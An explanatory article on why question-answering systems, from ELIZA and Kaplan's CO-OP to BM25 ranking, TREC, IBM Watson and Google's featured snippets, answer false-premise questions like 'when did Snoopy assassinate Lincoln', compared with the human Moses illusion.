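# Question-answering systems that match keywords and miss a false or absurd premise

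## How a false question gets a confident answer

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer rather than a list of documents. Such systems sometimes give a straight answer to a question that has none. In August 2022 Google described how its search engine had responded to the query "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which refers to the beagle in Charles Schulz's comic strip *Peanuts*. Google Search had returned a featured snippet, a passage from a web page shown above the search results as an answer, and highlighted an accurate date for Lincoln's death. IFLScience's *Google is about to stop answering your stupid questions* described the answer as, in effect, "1865". Arab News' *Google plays smart with plan to stop answering ‘silly questions’* (2022) described a fuller response that included the place, time, target and type of attack.

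All of those details are right, and Snoopy had nothing to do with any of them. Three parts of the question are enough to produce the answer. "Lincoln" and "assassinate" together pick out one event, which a vast number of web pages describe, and "when" picks out the date from those pages. The name of the killer contributes nothing, and the answer came out as if the user had never typed it. This is a reconstruction from the outside, since Google's account doesn't go into which words its software weighed, but it's the simplest one that fits. The general pattern is keyword matching: choosing an answer by the salient words it shares with the question, without using how those words relate to each other. (Google said that an update had cut the number of snippets on false premises by 40 percent.)

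### Presuppositions

A presupposition is something a person takes for granted in asking a question. Anyone who asks "When did Booth kill Lincoln?" takes for granted that Booth killed Lincoln. The answer "in 1865" is short for "Booth killed Lincoln in 1865", and the wrong answer "in 1866" is short for "Booth killed Lincoln in 1866". Every direct answer includes the claim that Booth killed Lincoln, so if that claim were false, every direct answer would be false too. A question with at least one false presupposition is a false-premise question.

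Most false-premise questions are much less silly than the one about Snoopy. A sensible person could ask "When did Thomas Edison invent the telephone?" because Edison was an inventor who worked on telephones. A good reply says that Edison didn't invent it, then adds that Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, which is probably what the person wanted to know.

The Snoopy question is absurd in a stricter sense because its premise could not be true. It links a cartoon dog to Lincoln's assassination, which took place 85 years before the dog's comic strip began. A brief reply can say that Snoopy is a fictional character and that John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln in 1865.

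The question "How old is the king of France?" assumes that France has a king, and a good reply points out that it doesn't. This is easy for France but harder for an obscure subject. If a patient asks about the side effects of a drug and the system finds no record of it, the system should say so rather than claim the drug doesn't exist, because the patient may have misspelled the name.

The question "What is Shakespeare's date of birth?" has no false premise, but no record of the date survives. The parish register gives only his baptism, on 26 April 1564. A good reply gives the baptism date and says the exact birth date is unknown. It would be a mistake for the reply to treat the question itself as false.

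Researchers have not always separated these cases. *CREPE* (2022), a study of questions from online forums, notes that earlier classifications labelled false-premise questions "unanswerable", along with questions for which the evidence is missing. It argues that a false-premise question does have a kind of answer, which consists of the false presupposition and its correction. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, grade replies accordingly, on a scale from 1 (the reply ignores or reinforces the false presupposition) to 5 (it clearly identifies the false presupposition and justifies the correction). They use a second scale for questions whose presuppositions are true, and a reply that wrongly disputes one gets a 1. A system that treated every question as suspect would score very well on the first scale but very badly on the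 second.

Estimates of how often people ask false-premise questions vary. Google called false premises "not very common" among searches but gave no number. *CREPE* found them in 25 percent of its forum questions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and put the share at about 13 percent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent. They warn that it may be higher in fields like medicine and law, where people asking for help know less. Presumably hardly any of these questions are absurd. Absurd questions are mainly useful for diagnosis, because nobody can defend the system by arguing that the premise was reasonable to believe.

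### A true answer to another question

The Snoopy answer, "1865", is the right answer to "When did someone assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", which is the question left after removing the killer's name. This basis in fact distinguishes it from what is usually called a "hallucination", where a language model produces a claim that has no basis, such as a court case that never happened.

Comparing an answer with reliable records exposes an invented court case, but it won't expose a problem with "1865", because the records all give that year. A check that looks only at the answer will pass it, even though the answer doesn't fit the question. The two faults can also occur together. A system that returns the full sentence "Snoopy assassinated Lincoln in 1865" has made a false statement that contains a true date.

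### The minimal-pair test

A minimal pair is two questions that differ in one word or phrase. Comparing the answers gives a fairly direct way to find out whether a system takes account of that word. For the killer's name it would run like this:

1. Ask "When did John Wilkes Booth assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" The answer should be 1865. If it isn't, the system lacks the basic fact and there is no point in going on.
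2. Ask the same question with Snoopy in Booth's place.
3. Ask it again with another impossible killer, say the Eiffel Tower.
4. As a control, keep Snoopy and change the victim to John F. Kennedy.

If the first three questions all get "1865" and the last gets "1963", the answer depends on the victim's name and not the killer's. The Snoopy answer alone is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the same system would answer with other names.

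Lee Harvey Oswald is another useful substitution because he did shoot a president, though not Lincoln. If a system rejects the questions about Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower but returns "1865" for Oswald, it is detecting strange combinations of words without checking who killed Lincoln.

The test covers only the system's output. Some part of the processing may register that the question is odd, and the system may answer anyway, perhaps because its design includes no way to decline. Its output would then look the same as if the name had no effect on the processing. Similarly, *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) mentions participants who answered a trick question and noticed the trick immediately afterwards. A changed answer doesn't prove understanding either, since the word "Snoopy" might have brought up pages about *Peanuts*. If a system's output varies from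 one run to the next, each question needs several runs before a difference means much.

### The Moses illusion

People make a milder version of this mistake. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most say "two", including people who know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It's the standard example of a semantic illusion, in which someone misses a wrong word in a question despite knowing the correct fact.

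Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981, in *From words to meaning*. They showed people questions on a computer, one at a time for five seconds each, according to the survey of experiments in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002). They also warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that 52.3 percent of the responses to the distorted questions were still illusory, even though the people who gave them had the relevant knowledge. The experiment contained only four such questions, too few to support so precise a figure. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether each was true or false, and the rate fell to 26.5 percent.

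Their third experiment was in effect a minimal-pair test on people, with Noah replaced by other names, including Adam, Abraham and Nixon. Names closer in meaning to Noah fooled more people, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon. Later accounts disagree about the rates. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3 percent for all the names that still fooled people, while Büttner lists 35.8 percent for the basic version, 33.2 percent for the variation in meaning and 13.5 percent for the variation in sound. Büttner's figures seem more likely, because 52.3 is also the number from the first experiment and may have been copied by mistake into the summary of the third. Her 13.5 percent is an odd average, though, because the four items behind it scored 0, 0, 1 and 53 percent.

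Sound does seem to play some part, though. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked people for the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, and people usually accepted the question even though they knew he was a jazz musician. In Büttner's table of their results, people responded correctly to 91 percent of questions with an unrelated wrong name, 70 percent where the wrong name was close in meaning to the right one, and 51 percent where it was close in both meaning and sound.

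Why does this happen? Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested four explanations, which Kamas and colleagues summarize:

- People might notice the error and politely ignore it. In that case spotting errors should be easier than answering the gist of a question, which requires the extra step of overlooking them. Participants were in fact faster and made fewer errors when the instructions told them to answer the gist.
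- People might never take in the wrong word. But when participants read the questions word by word, they spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.
- People might fail to bring the relevant fact to mind. Studying the facts beforehand made participants quicker and better informed, but no better at catching the errors.
- People might compare the question with memory only roughly. This was the explanation left standing.

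On this partial-match account, a reader checks the concepts in a question against a stored memory and accepts them once the overlap passes some threshold. Moses, a biblical figure, overlaps with Noah enough to be accepted some of the time, but Nixon doesn't, so the reader notices the mismatch. Arguing by elimination is only as reliable as the list of candidate explanations, but this account also predicts that closeness in meaning matters, which the other three don't obviously predict.

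The search engine's error also differs somewhat from the human one. Snoopy is at least as far in meaning from John Wilkes Booth as Nixon is from Noah, and a person who knows anything about Lincoln's death would notice the wrong name. Even a rough comparison of the killer in the question with the killer on record should have prevented the snippet, so it looks as if the search engine never made one. Varying how close the wrong word is to the right one can therefore help to distinguish the two kinds of failure. At least one language model has shown the human pattern. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, found that ChatGPT noticed fewer errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one.

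Speckmann and Unkelbach used money to test whether participants gave illusory answers because they weren't trying. They asked 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always included the options "can't say" (correct for a distorted question) and "don't know" (a free pass). In the first of four experiments, which had no money at stake, students picked the illusory answer 49 percent of the time. In two later experiments, some participants gained or lost 30 cents per answer and could earn up to €12 on top of their basic payment. Across those two experiments, participants averaged 8.92 illusory answers out of 20 without incentives and 7.78 with the high incentives. The effect was statistically significant in the pooled data and in one of the two experiments, but not in the other.

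The money seems to have produced that small gain by making people more cautious, not better at detection. They chose "don't know" more often, while the number of correct answers stayed flat. Each illusory answer avoided cost roughly €4 in payments.

Kamas and colleagues separated sensitivity, the ability to tell a distorted question from a sound one, from bias, the general readiness to call any question distorted. Asking some participants only to look for distortions, without answering the questions, didn't reliably improve sensitivity. These participants missed 38 percent of the distortions, against 37 percent for those who also had to answer, and they rejected more of the sound questions. Printing the suspect word in capitals ("MOSES") raised sensitivity somewhat, and the share of missed distortions fell from 34 to 25 percent. But the capitals also affected bias. In one of the two experiments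 that used them, participants wrongly responded "can't say" to 9 percent of sound questions, up from 4 percent.

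## Keyword programs, database interfaces and IBM Watson, 1966–2013

Long before Google existed, computer programs replied to sentences while ignoring most of the words in them. The best-known early example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. A user typed a remark on a typewriter connected to the computer, and ELIZA typed back something a psychotherapist might say.

### ELIZA's ranked keywords

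ELIZA worked from a script, which was a list of keywords with rules attached to each. The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords. The script's author could give each keyword a rank, so that some counted for more than others. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand:

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up every word in the script.
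2. When it finds a keyword that outranks all the earlier ones, it puts that keyword at the top of a list. Any other keyword goes to the bottom.
3. At a comma or full stop it deletes text. If it has already found a keyword, it deletes everything after the mark, and otherwise it deletes everything before it.
4. It takes the keyword at the top of the list and tries the templates attached to it until one fits the sentence.
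5. It builds the reply from a stock phrase and some of the pieces.

Weizenbaum explained keyword ranks with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". Both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Without ranks, the program would pick "I" because it comes first, and would repeat the sentence back ("You say you know everybody laughed at you"). Weizenbaum thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so he ranked it higher, and the reply became "Who in particular are you thinking of". That reply doesn't depend on the word "laughed", so "I know everybody admired me" would get the same one.

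The templates could also copy words without using their meaning. One turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", where BLAH is Weizenbaum's placeholder. This works well for "I am very unhappy these days", but it would also turn "I am married to the Eiffel Tower" into "How long have you been married to the Eiffel Tower", a question that presupposes the marriage.

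ELIZA wouldn't have given a wrong answer to the Snoopy question, though, because it never stated facts. Weizenbaum's rules gave "when" the same replies as "what", including "Why do you ask". He had chosen the psychotherapist's role because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose.

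Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal it. He also wanted the successor to notice the contradiction if a man said he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife. ELIZA couldn't do that, because it threw away nearly everything the user typed.

### A database interface that corrected the user

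Jerrold Kaplan, at the University of Pennsylvania, built CO-OP, a program that let people question a database in English and revealed users' misunderstandings. Kaplan described it in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) and in a journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982).

Kaplan illustrated the problem with an imaginary conversation between a person and an ordinary database program. The person asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the program replies "Nil", meaning that the list is empty. Asked whether anyone failed the course, it answers no, and asked how many people passed, it answers zero. The person has to ask whether the university gave the course that spring to learn that it didn't. Every reply is correct, but the first one alone suggests that the whole class did well. Kaplan called this kind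 of behaviour stonewalling.

This is slightly different from what goes wrong with the Snoopy question, which has no correct direct answer. The question about the Fs does have one, "none". Kaplan therefore distinguished a presupposition, which follows from every direct answer, from what he called a presumption, which follows from all the direct answers except one. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took the exams, since "yes" implies it and "no" doesn't. Someone who knew that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer and have no reason to ask. So the question gives away what the person believes, and a bare "no" leaves a false belief in place. (Strictly, then, the question about CIS500 isn't a false-premise question. Kaplan's definition of a presumption covers presuppositions as well, and CO-OP's check didn't need to separate them.)

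CO-OP turned each question into a small graph. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" the graph is a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. Each connected piece of the chain is a question the database can answer separately, such as whether there are any Linguistics courses or whether any students got Fs. If the full question returned results, CO-OP printed them and checked nothing further. If it returned nothing, CO-OP searched the smaller pieces (nine in this chain) for the smallest one that was also empty. In a database with no Linguistics courses, it would reply "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

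The same steps would work for the CIS500 question. The database presumably has students, grades and a course called CIS500, but it has nothing linking CIS500 to spring 1977, and the system would report this.

They would also catch the harder version of the Snoopy question, which replaces Booth with Lee Harvey Oswald. In a database of assassinations with columns for the killer, the victim and the date, Oswald and Lincoln would both appear, but not in the same row.

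Kaplan didn't have to write down any general knowledge about universities, because the wording of the question supplied the pieces to check and the database supplied the facts. The check also added no time when the first search succeeded.

Kaplan tried CO-OP on a working database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research used to keep track of the people and projects using its computers. One of his questions, "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?", presupposes that there is only one contact, but there was one for each project. Since the result wasn't empty, CO-OP printed the whole list without flagging the mistake. Nobody would mind in this case, and Kaplan counted it as acceptable sloppiness, but other false presuppositions could go undetected in the same way.

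### Why the check needs a closed database

In the same session Kaplan imagined the head of a computer science department looking for research money. Asked who sponsored research in computer science, CO-OP replied, "I don't know of anyone that sponsors research in computer science." The database covered the users of one research centre, so an empty result meant only that it listed no such sponsor. CO-OP's wording was careful, but a reader who took it to mean that nobody sponsored such research would have been misled, since Kaplan's own paper acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation.

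A university's list of courses is a much better case. If the list is complete, a course that isn't on it didn't run. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as false. It's reasonable when one organisation both decides the facts and records them.

Nobody keeps such a record for the web. A village may have had a flood that no web page mentions, so finding nothing about it proves very little. A web search also rarely returns an empty result, the trigger for CO-OP's check. Web pages contain sentences rather than separate columns for killers and victims, so a program has to work out who did what to whom.

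A program can still check a premise against the web. Many pages identify John Wilkes Booth as the man who shot Lincoln, which is enough to rule out Snoopy even if no page mentions that Snoopy didn't do it. But the program has to extract the killer's name from those pages and compare it with the one in the question, and ranking pages by the words they contain doesn't include that step.

### BM25 and the missing word

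BM25 is the standard formula for that kind of ranking. Stephen Robertson and his colleagues at City University in London developed it in the early 1990s for a search system called Okapi. It gives each page a score for a query, and the search system lists the pages from the highest score down. One common version is:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

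$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\right)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $D$ is the page, $Q$ is the query and $t$ is one word of the query.
- $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word appears on the page.
- $|D|$ is the length of the page in words, and $L$ is the average length of all the pages.
- $N$ is the number of pages in the collection, and $n(t)$ is the number that contain the word.
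- $\text{IDF}(t)$, the inverse document frequency, is the weight of the word. Rare words get a high weight.
- $k_1$ and $b$ are settings that the designer chooses, often 1.2 and 0.75.

The fraction in the first formula grows each time a word is repeated, but by less each time. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a page of average length, it equals 1 for a word that appears once, about 1.57 for three appearances and about 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches 2.2. The setting $b$ makes a word count for less on a long page, because a long page is likely to contain more words of every kind.

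If a word isn't on the page, $f(t,D)$ is zero, which makes the fraction zero. The word then adds nothing to the score, and the formula never subtracts anything from it.

In this example, software searches a million pages of equal length to answer "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" **Every count in this table is invented.** The example leaves out "when" and "did", which are so common that they hardly matter, and assumes that the software matches "assassinated" with "assassinate".

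| Query word | Pages with the word | Weight (IDF) | Page about Lincoln's death | Page about Snoopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snoopy | 1,000 | 6.91 | absent: 0 | 20 times: 14.34 |
| assassinate | 10,000 | 4.61 | 4 times: 7.79 | absent: 0 |
| abraham | 20,000 | 3.91 | 3 times: 6.15 | absent: 0 |
| lincoln | 25,000 | 3.69 | 10 times: 7.25 | absent: 0 |
| **Total** | | | **21.19** | **14.34** |

"Snoopy", the word that makes the question false, has by far the highest weight in the query. The Lincoln page still ranks first without it because the three words that describe the real event have a greater combined weight. A program that then looks for a date on that page will find 1865.

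A small change in wording can reverse the result. If someone asks "When did Snoopy shoot Lincoln?" instead, the question no longer contains "Abraham", and software that only trims the endings of words won't match "shoot" to a page that says Booth "shot" Lincoln. The Lincoln page then scores 7.25 points, all from "Lincoln", and ranks below the Snoopy page, which scores 14.34. The system might then answer 1950, the year the comic strip began, which is no better.

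A single word can also put a page first if it is rare enough. With the original question and the same page counts for the other words, the Snoopy page would come first if "Snoopy" appeared on 36 or fewer of the million pages. A page that contained all four words three times each would score about 30 and rank above both. News stories about Google's mistake contain all four words, so a search of this kind might now find a page that explains what's wrong with the question. That would be luck, because the formula would rank a joke page about Snoopy's murder trial just as highly.

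Subtracting points for missing words would help with the Snoopy example, but it would hurt many sensible searches. A good page may say "killed" where the user typed "assassinated", or the user may have misspelled a name. Ignoring a missing word lets a search engine cope with both.

A low score also doesn't reveal a bad question. The score depends on how many words the query has and how rare they are, so it can be used to compare two pages for the same query, but not much else. There is no fixed score below which a page fails to answer the question. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "When did Abraham Lincoln assassinate Snoopy?" would produce the same table.

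### TREC questions with no answer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether systems could report that they had found no answer. It did this at TREC, its regular comparison of search systems, which had included question answering since 1999. At first, every question had an answer in the document collection. NIST dropped that guarantee in 2001, according to the overview in its *Proceedings* (2001), and let systems return "NIL" to indicate that the collection held no answer.

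NIST's *Main Task* page lists 49 questions with no known answer in the documents, about a tenth of the 492 that counted towards the scores. A program that replied "NIL" to everything would therefore have got 10 percent right without reading a document. Systems could also give up to five ranked answers, with full credit for a correct first answer and a fifth of that for a correct fifth one. Putting "NIL" fifth every time would have added about 0.02 to a score that runs from 0 to 1, in exchange for giving up one weak guess per question. The number of correct NILs therefore means little without the number of wrong ones.

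The entrants' summaries in the *Proceedings* tend to give only overall scores, without separate ones for these 49 questions. The overall scores were often low. Philip Rennert's system analysed language very little, and picked strings centred on the words that appeared most often near the search terms. It scored 0.2, which he called medium. A team from the University of Illinois ran its system on about 60 percent of the questions and got a third of those right. When a system misses most of the answers that exist, its failure to find one is poor evidence that there is none.

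The University of Montreal's QUANTUM used a more specific method for NIL questions. It fetched paragraphs with Okapi, extracted candidate answers from them, and looked for a sharp drop in score between one candidate and the next. This works without a fixed score threshold, but it probably wouldn't have helped with the Snoopy question. "1865" appears often in pages about Lincoln's death, so it should stand out from the other candidates about as clearly as it does when the question names Booth.

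InsightSoft's system had a better chance, because it searched for fixed patterns of wording that tend to express an answer. A pattern like "X assassinated Y in [year]" restores some of the structure that BM25 ignores. It would match many sentences with Booth as X and almost none with Snoopy. However, the system would have to require the killer's name, since a looser pattern, "Y died in [year]", would return 1865. A team from Sun Microsystems identified the missing step when it reviewed its results from the year before, saying it needed more work on the question "Does this retrieved passage actually answer the question?"

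TREC kept such questions in later rounds, and NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* page lists 30 of them. But a system got full credit for a bare "NIL" whether the answer was missing or the question had a false premise. Kaplan had complained about this reply in the 1970s.

### Watson and Toronto

IBM built its Watson system to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants identify something from a clue. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's most successful players on television, but made a famous mistake in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. The correct answer was Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?"

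Watson answered "Toronto" without applying the category, which called for a U.S. city. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* reports project leader David Ferrucci's explanation that the program probably hadn't identified a U.S. location as a requirement. There is also a Toronto in Illinois, too small to have an airport, and the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League. Facts like these could have linked "Toronto" to "American" in the text that Watson drew on.

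IBM published a fuller version of Ferrucci's account on its *Building a Smarter Planet* blog. Category names on *Jeopardy!* are often puns or loose hints, and the right answer doesn't always fit them literally, so Watson had learned in training to give them a low weight. It would have given the words "U.S. city" much more weight if they had appeared in the clue itself. Watson had also found little evidence connecting either city's airports with the war.

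A low weight was probably sensible on average. If category names often mislead, a program that treats them as strict requirements will reject many correct answers. But a human player can see that "U.S. Cities" isn't a pun, so the answer must be in the United States, however strong the other evidence for a foreign city. Watson treated this requirement as one more piece of evidence to add up. BM25 treats "Snoopy" in much the same way, although Watson did much more than match keywords.

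Watson gave its wrong answer, Toronto, a confidence of only 14 percent, with Chicago close behind at 11. In the ordinary rounds Watson buzzed only when its confidence was high enough, so it would not have buzzed on this clue, but the final round requires every contestant to write a response. Watson's answer appeared on the screen with five question marks after it, and Watson had bet only $947.

Watson could abstain, but the rules of the game didn't allow it here. I'm wary of treating its 14 percent confidence as a sign that it had detected the conflict with the category.

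Chicago fits the category but got a lower figure. The confidence was low because the evidence for every candidate was thin. A question about Snoopy and Lincoln poses the opposite problem. There is so much evidence for 1865 that a measure of this kind might well be high.

### Levesque's crocodile

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made this complaint in general terms in a 2013 lecture, *On Our Best Behaviour*. He argued that a program can produce the right answer by a shortcut, and that researchers studying intelligence should use questions on which such shortcuts fail. One of his examples was "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?"

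A steeplechase is a race over hedges and ditches. Hardly anyone has thought about crocodiles in this connection, but most people can work it out. A crocodile has short legs and the hedges are high, so it couldn't get over them, and the answer is no. In 2013 a program was unlikely to find that answer written down anywhere. (It's easier now, because people have written about Levesque's lecture.)

A system can take a shortcut when asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase: it searches for any evidence of crocodiles in steeplechases, finds none, and answers no. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to the web. The answer is right, but the system reaches it without considering the crocodile's legs.

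A question about a gazelle defeats the trick. There's no record of gazelles in steeplechases either, so the program answers no again. But a gazelle is fast and jumps very well, so the sensible answer is that it probably could run one. The two questions form a minimal pair, and the program fails it because it gives the same answer for both animals.

The gazelle example shows that a correct answer about the crocodile is weak evidence of understanding, and that this particular trick isn't good enough. Levesque wanted to show something stronger, that answering such questions well takes knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it. The example doesn't establish that, because someone can always come up with a better trick. For instance, a program could count how often each animal's name appears near the word "jump" and say yes if the count is high, which would probably get both the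 gazelle and the crocodile right.

The new trick fails on a question about a flea. Fleas are famous for jumping, so the program wrongly answers yes. The programmer could add a rule about size, and a critic could then look for an animal that defeats that rule. No finite number of these rounds shows that every possible shortcut fails. It also gets harder to say what makes the program's method a trick, because with the size rule it takes account of jumping ability and body size, which are roughly the things a person would think about.

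Levesque replies that if the questioner can keep changing the questions, the easiest way to get them all right may be to know about animals and hedges. That prediction about programs seems plausible to me, but only testing it can settle the matter.

"In what year did a crocodile first win the Grand National?" assumes that a crocodile has won, whereas "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" can be answered "no". A program that matched "first" and "Grand National" might return 1839, the year of the first official race. The closed-world trick, which treats anything missing from the data as false, would catch the mistake, because the Grand National has a complete list of winners and no crocodile is on it. The trick fails for the gazelle question because nobody has a complete list of what gazelles could do in a race.

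## Answer boxes in search engines, 2014–2022

The TREC systems ranked documents, picked a passage and pulled a short answer out of it. In January 2014 Google began doing something similar for the public with featured snippets. It already took some direct answers from the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts such as the date of Mother's Day. The Outline's *Google’s featured snippets are worse than fake news* described that database as very reliable. But snippets come from other people's web pages, and Search Engine Land's *When Google Gets It Wrong* pointed out that nobody at Google reviewed them before they appeared.

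As far as Google has explained it, the process goes like this:

1. The search engine ranks web pages for the query, as it does for any search. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, told the trade press that snippets generally come from the top results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM*.
2. It picks a passage from one of those pages. Google's help page mentions only two criteria, how well the text answers the question and how helpful it is.
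3. For some questions it also prints a few words in larger type above the passage, which Google calls a callout. For a search about how long sunlight takes to reach the earth, the callout was "8 and ⅓ minutes".

In January 2018 Google described a search result that ignored part of the question. People who searched for "How did the Romans tell time at night" got a snippet about sundials, which are useless in the dark, although the right answer, water clocks, was on the same page. The snippet answered the shorter question "How did Romans tell time". Many pages discuss Roman sundials, so Google had plenty of data for that question. It had much less for the full question, so it used an answer to the shorter one.

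Google hasn't said whether the Snoopy answer came from the same fallback, though the fallback would explain it. Google was also considering labeling near-matches by printing the shorter question above the snippet. A label on the Snoopy answer would have shown the user that the killer's name was missing from the shorter question. Google said it might not use the label more widely if its tests showed that people often understood near-matches without it.

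### One answer instead of ten links

In March 2017, people who asked Google whether Barack Obama was planning a coup saw a conspiracy theory in the answer box, but they could scroll down to an ABC News story debunking it, as Search Engine Land's *Google's “One True Answer” problem* noted. People who asked Google Home, the company's voice-controlled speaker, heard only the conspiracy theory. TechSpot added that the speaker gave them no option to hear other answers.

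Google's reason for reading out a single passage was that a list of ten links doesn't work as well by voice. The device named the web page, and the listener could find a link to it in an app, but checking it meant picking up a phone, which a voice assistant is supposed to make unnecessary. Martin Potthast of Leipzig University, in a contribution to *Conversational Search* (2020), observed that voice systems usually don't even convey that other answers exist.

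Amazon's assistant, Alexa, responded to the coup question by saying that it couldn't find the answer, Android Authority reported. That was the better response here. Amazon drew its answers more narrowly than Google, from databases and vetted sources, which made Alexa less prone to bad answers but also less useful for questions such as whether a guinea pig can eat grapes. Danny Sullivan, the founder of Search Engine Land, once asked Google Home that question while standing at his refrigerator and got an answer at once.

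Sullivan estimated that Google handled over 5 billion searches a day and showed snippets for about 15 percent of them, or at least 750 million snippets a day. A marketing agency called Stone Temple tested snippets and related formats in 2017 and found them 97.4 percent accurate. If that rate held for every snippet, about 20 million a day would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, since the test also covered Knowledge Graph answers and the agency's questions may not have resembled typical searches.

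### The king, the coup and the Klan

In November 2014 a search for "king of united states" returned Barack Obama. Like the question about the king of France, the query presupposes that there is a king. The answer came from an article on Breitbart, a conservative news site, titled "All Hail King Barack Obama, Emperor of the United States of America", which Softpedia quoted. The article was a political attack with a sarcastic title, and the software had matched the words "king" and "United States" in that title.

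A reporter then wrote about the error for Search Engine Land, and his article replaced Breitbart's as the source of the snippet. Google still gave Obama as the answer, but for a few hours the box showed the reporter's photograph instead, as he recounted in Search Engine Roundtable's *When Obama & I Became King Of The United States* (2014).

Ranking had found a suitable new page, which accurately explained what was wrong with the answer. But any article about this mistake has to repeat it, and the extraction step evidently copied the name without the sentence around it. Reporters for a syndicated story in NDTV got the same answer in March 2017, more than two years later.

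The coup question differs slightly because it has a correct direct answer, "no". The snippet cited an "exclusive video" from the Western Center for Journalism, then suggested that Obama might be planning a communist coup. John (2017), in *Google Home Served Up Conspiracy Theories About Barack Obama*, reported that the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones had recorded the Google Home speaker reading the snippet aloud.

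In this case, the words matched a page that presented the falsehood seriously, though it hedged with "could" and "may". Ingram (2017), in *Google’s Fake News Problem Could Be Worse Than on Facebook*, identified the source as a site called Secrets of the Fed, while International Business Times traced the answer to a story that Western Journalism published in February 2014. Ingram is probably right about the page Google quoted, since the snippet refers to the Western Center for Journalism as an outside source. The Western Journalism story may be where the claim began.

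The snippet also put the coup at the end of Obama's term in 2016. By the time Cellan-Jones asked, Obama had left office and no coup had happened. Comparing the passage's date with the current date would have cast doubt on the answer.

The third case came up in a history lecture on the Ku Klux Klan by Peter Shulman, a professor at Case Western Reserve University. A student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member, and Shulman thought it unlikely. Another student looked it up on his phone and said that Harding and four other presidents had been members.

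The Outline traced the answer to an article on Trent Online, a Nigerian news site that had copied it from another site. This article also made the false claim in earnest, citing only the Klan's website and David Barton, whom The Outline called a pseudo-historian. Shulman said that no president had been in the Klan. The Outline was a little more careful about Harry Truman, who had met with Klansmen, but found no good evidence that the others had been members.

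Queries with the same meaning could produce different results. According to Search Engine Land's *Four US presidents in the KKK?*, "presidents in the klan" and "presidents in the kkk" produced the same list of four, but "presidents in the ku klux klan" produced a slightly different list from another page. A few days later, reporters for the syndicated story got a similar answer from a different source, so removing one bad page wouldn't have been enough.

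Pages like these ended up in the box because people who believe that presidents joined the Klan write about "presidents in the Klan", while most historians have no reason to write a page saying that none did. The syndicated story made a similar point about rumours that Hillary Clinton was an alcoholic, which far more articles spread than examined.

Google described a related problem in which the search "are reptiles good pets" returned a snippet in favour of reptiles and "are reptiles bad pets" returned one against them. The software used the one word that differed to find a page that agreed with each question. For a question with a false premise, the page that agrees most closely is one that shares the premise. In a later investigation, covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds*, Sarah Presch found that snippets could take opposing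 statements from the same article, depending on how she phrased the search.

### Sullivan's "One True Answer" criticism

In March 2017 Sullivan wrote that Google was presenting a guess as the "One True Answer". Any of the ten ordinary results might also be wrong, but Google didn't single one of them out as the best. He thought most of the bad answers appeared because the software had chosen badly, not because political activists had planted them, and that they embarrassed the left and the right about equally.

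Google could have dropped snippets, but Sullivan expected it to keep them because they gave its speaker an advantage over Amazon's. He suggested using them only for spoken questions, since people at a screen can compare ten results. He also considered limiting them to vetted sites, but any sensible vetting would approve *Slate*, and Google had used a *Slate* opinion piece to answer a question about whether Donald Trump was paranoid. Finally, the speaker could introduce an answer as "our best guess" instead of just naming the source.

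Google replied that a snippet was "an automatic and algorithmic match to a given search query" and that the content came from other sites. It apologised for any offence and said it worked quickly to remove snippets that broke its policies once someone alerted it. Sullivan had already explained that relying on complaints was a weakness, because someone who asks whether Obama is planning a coup may welcome an answer saying that he is, and the people who would object rarely run the search.

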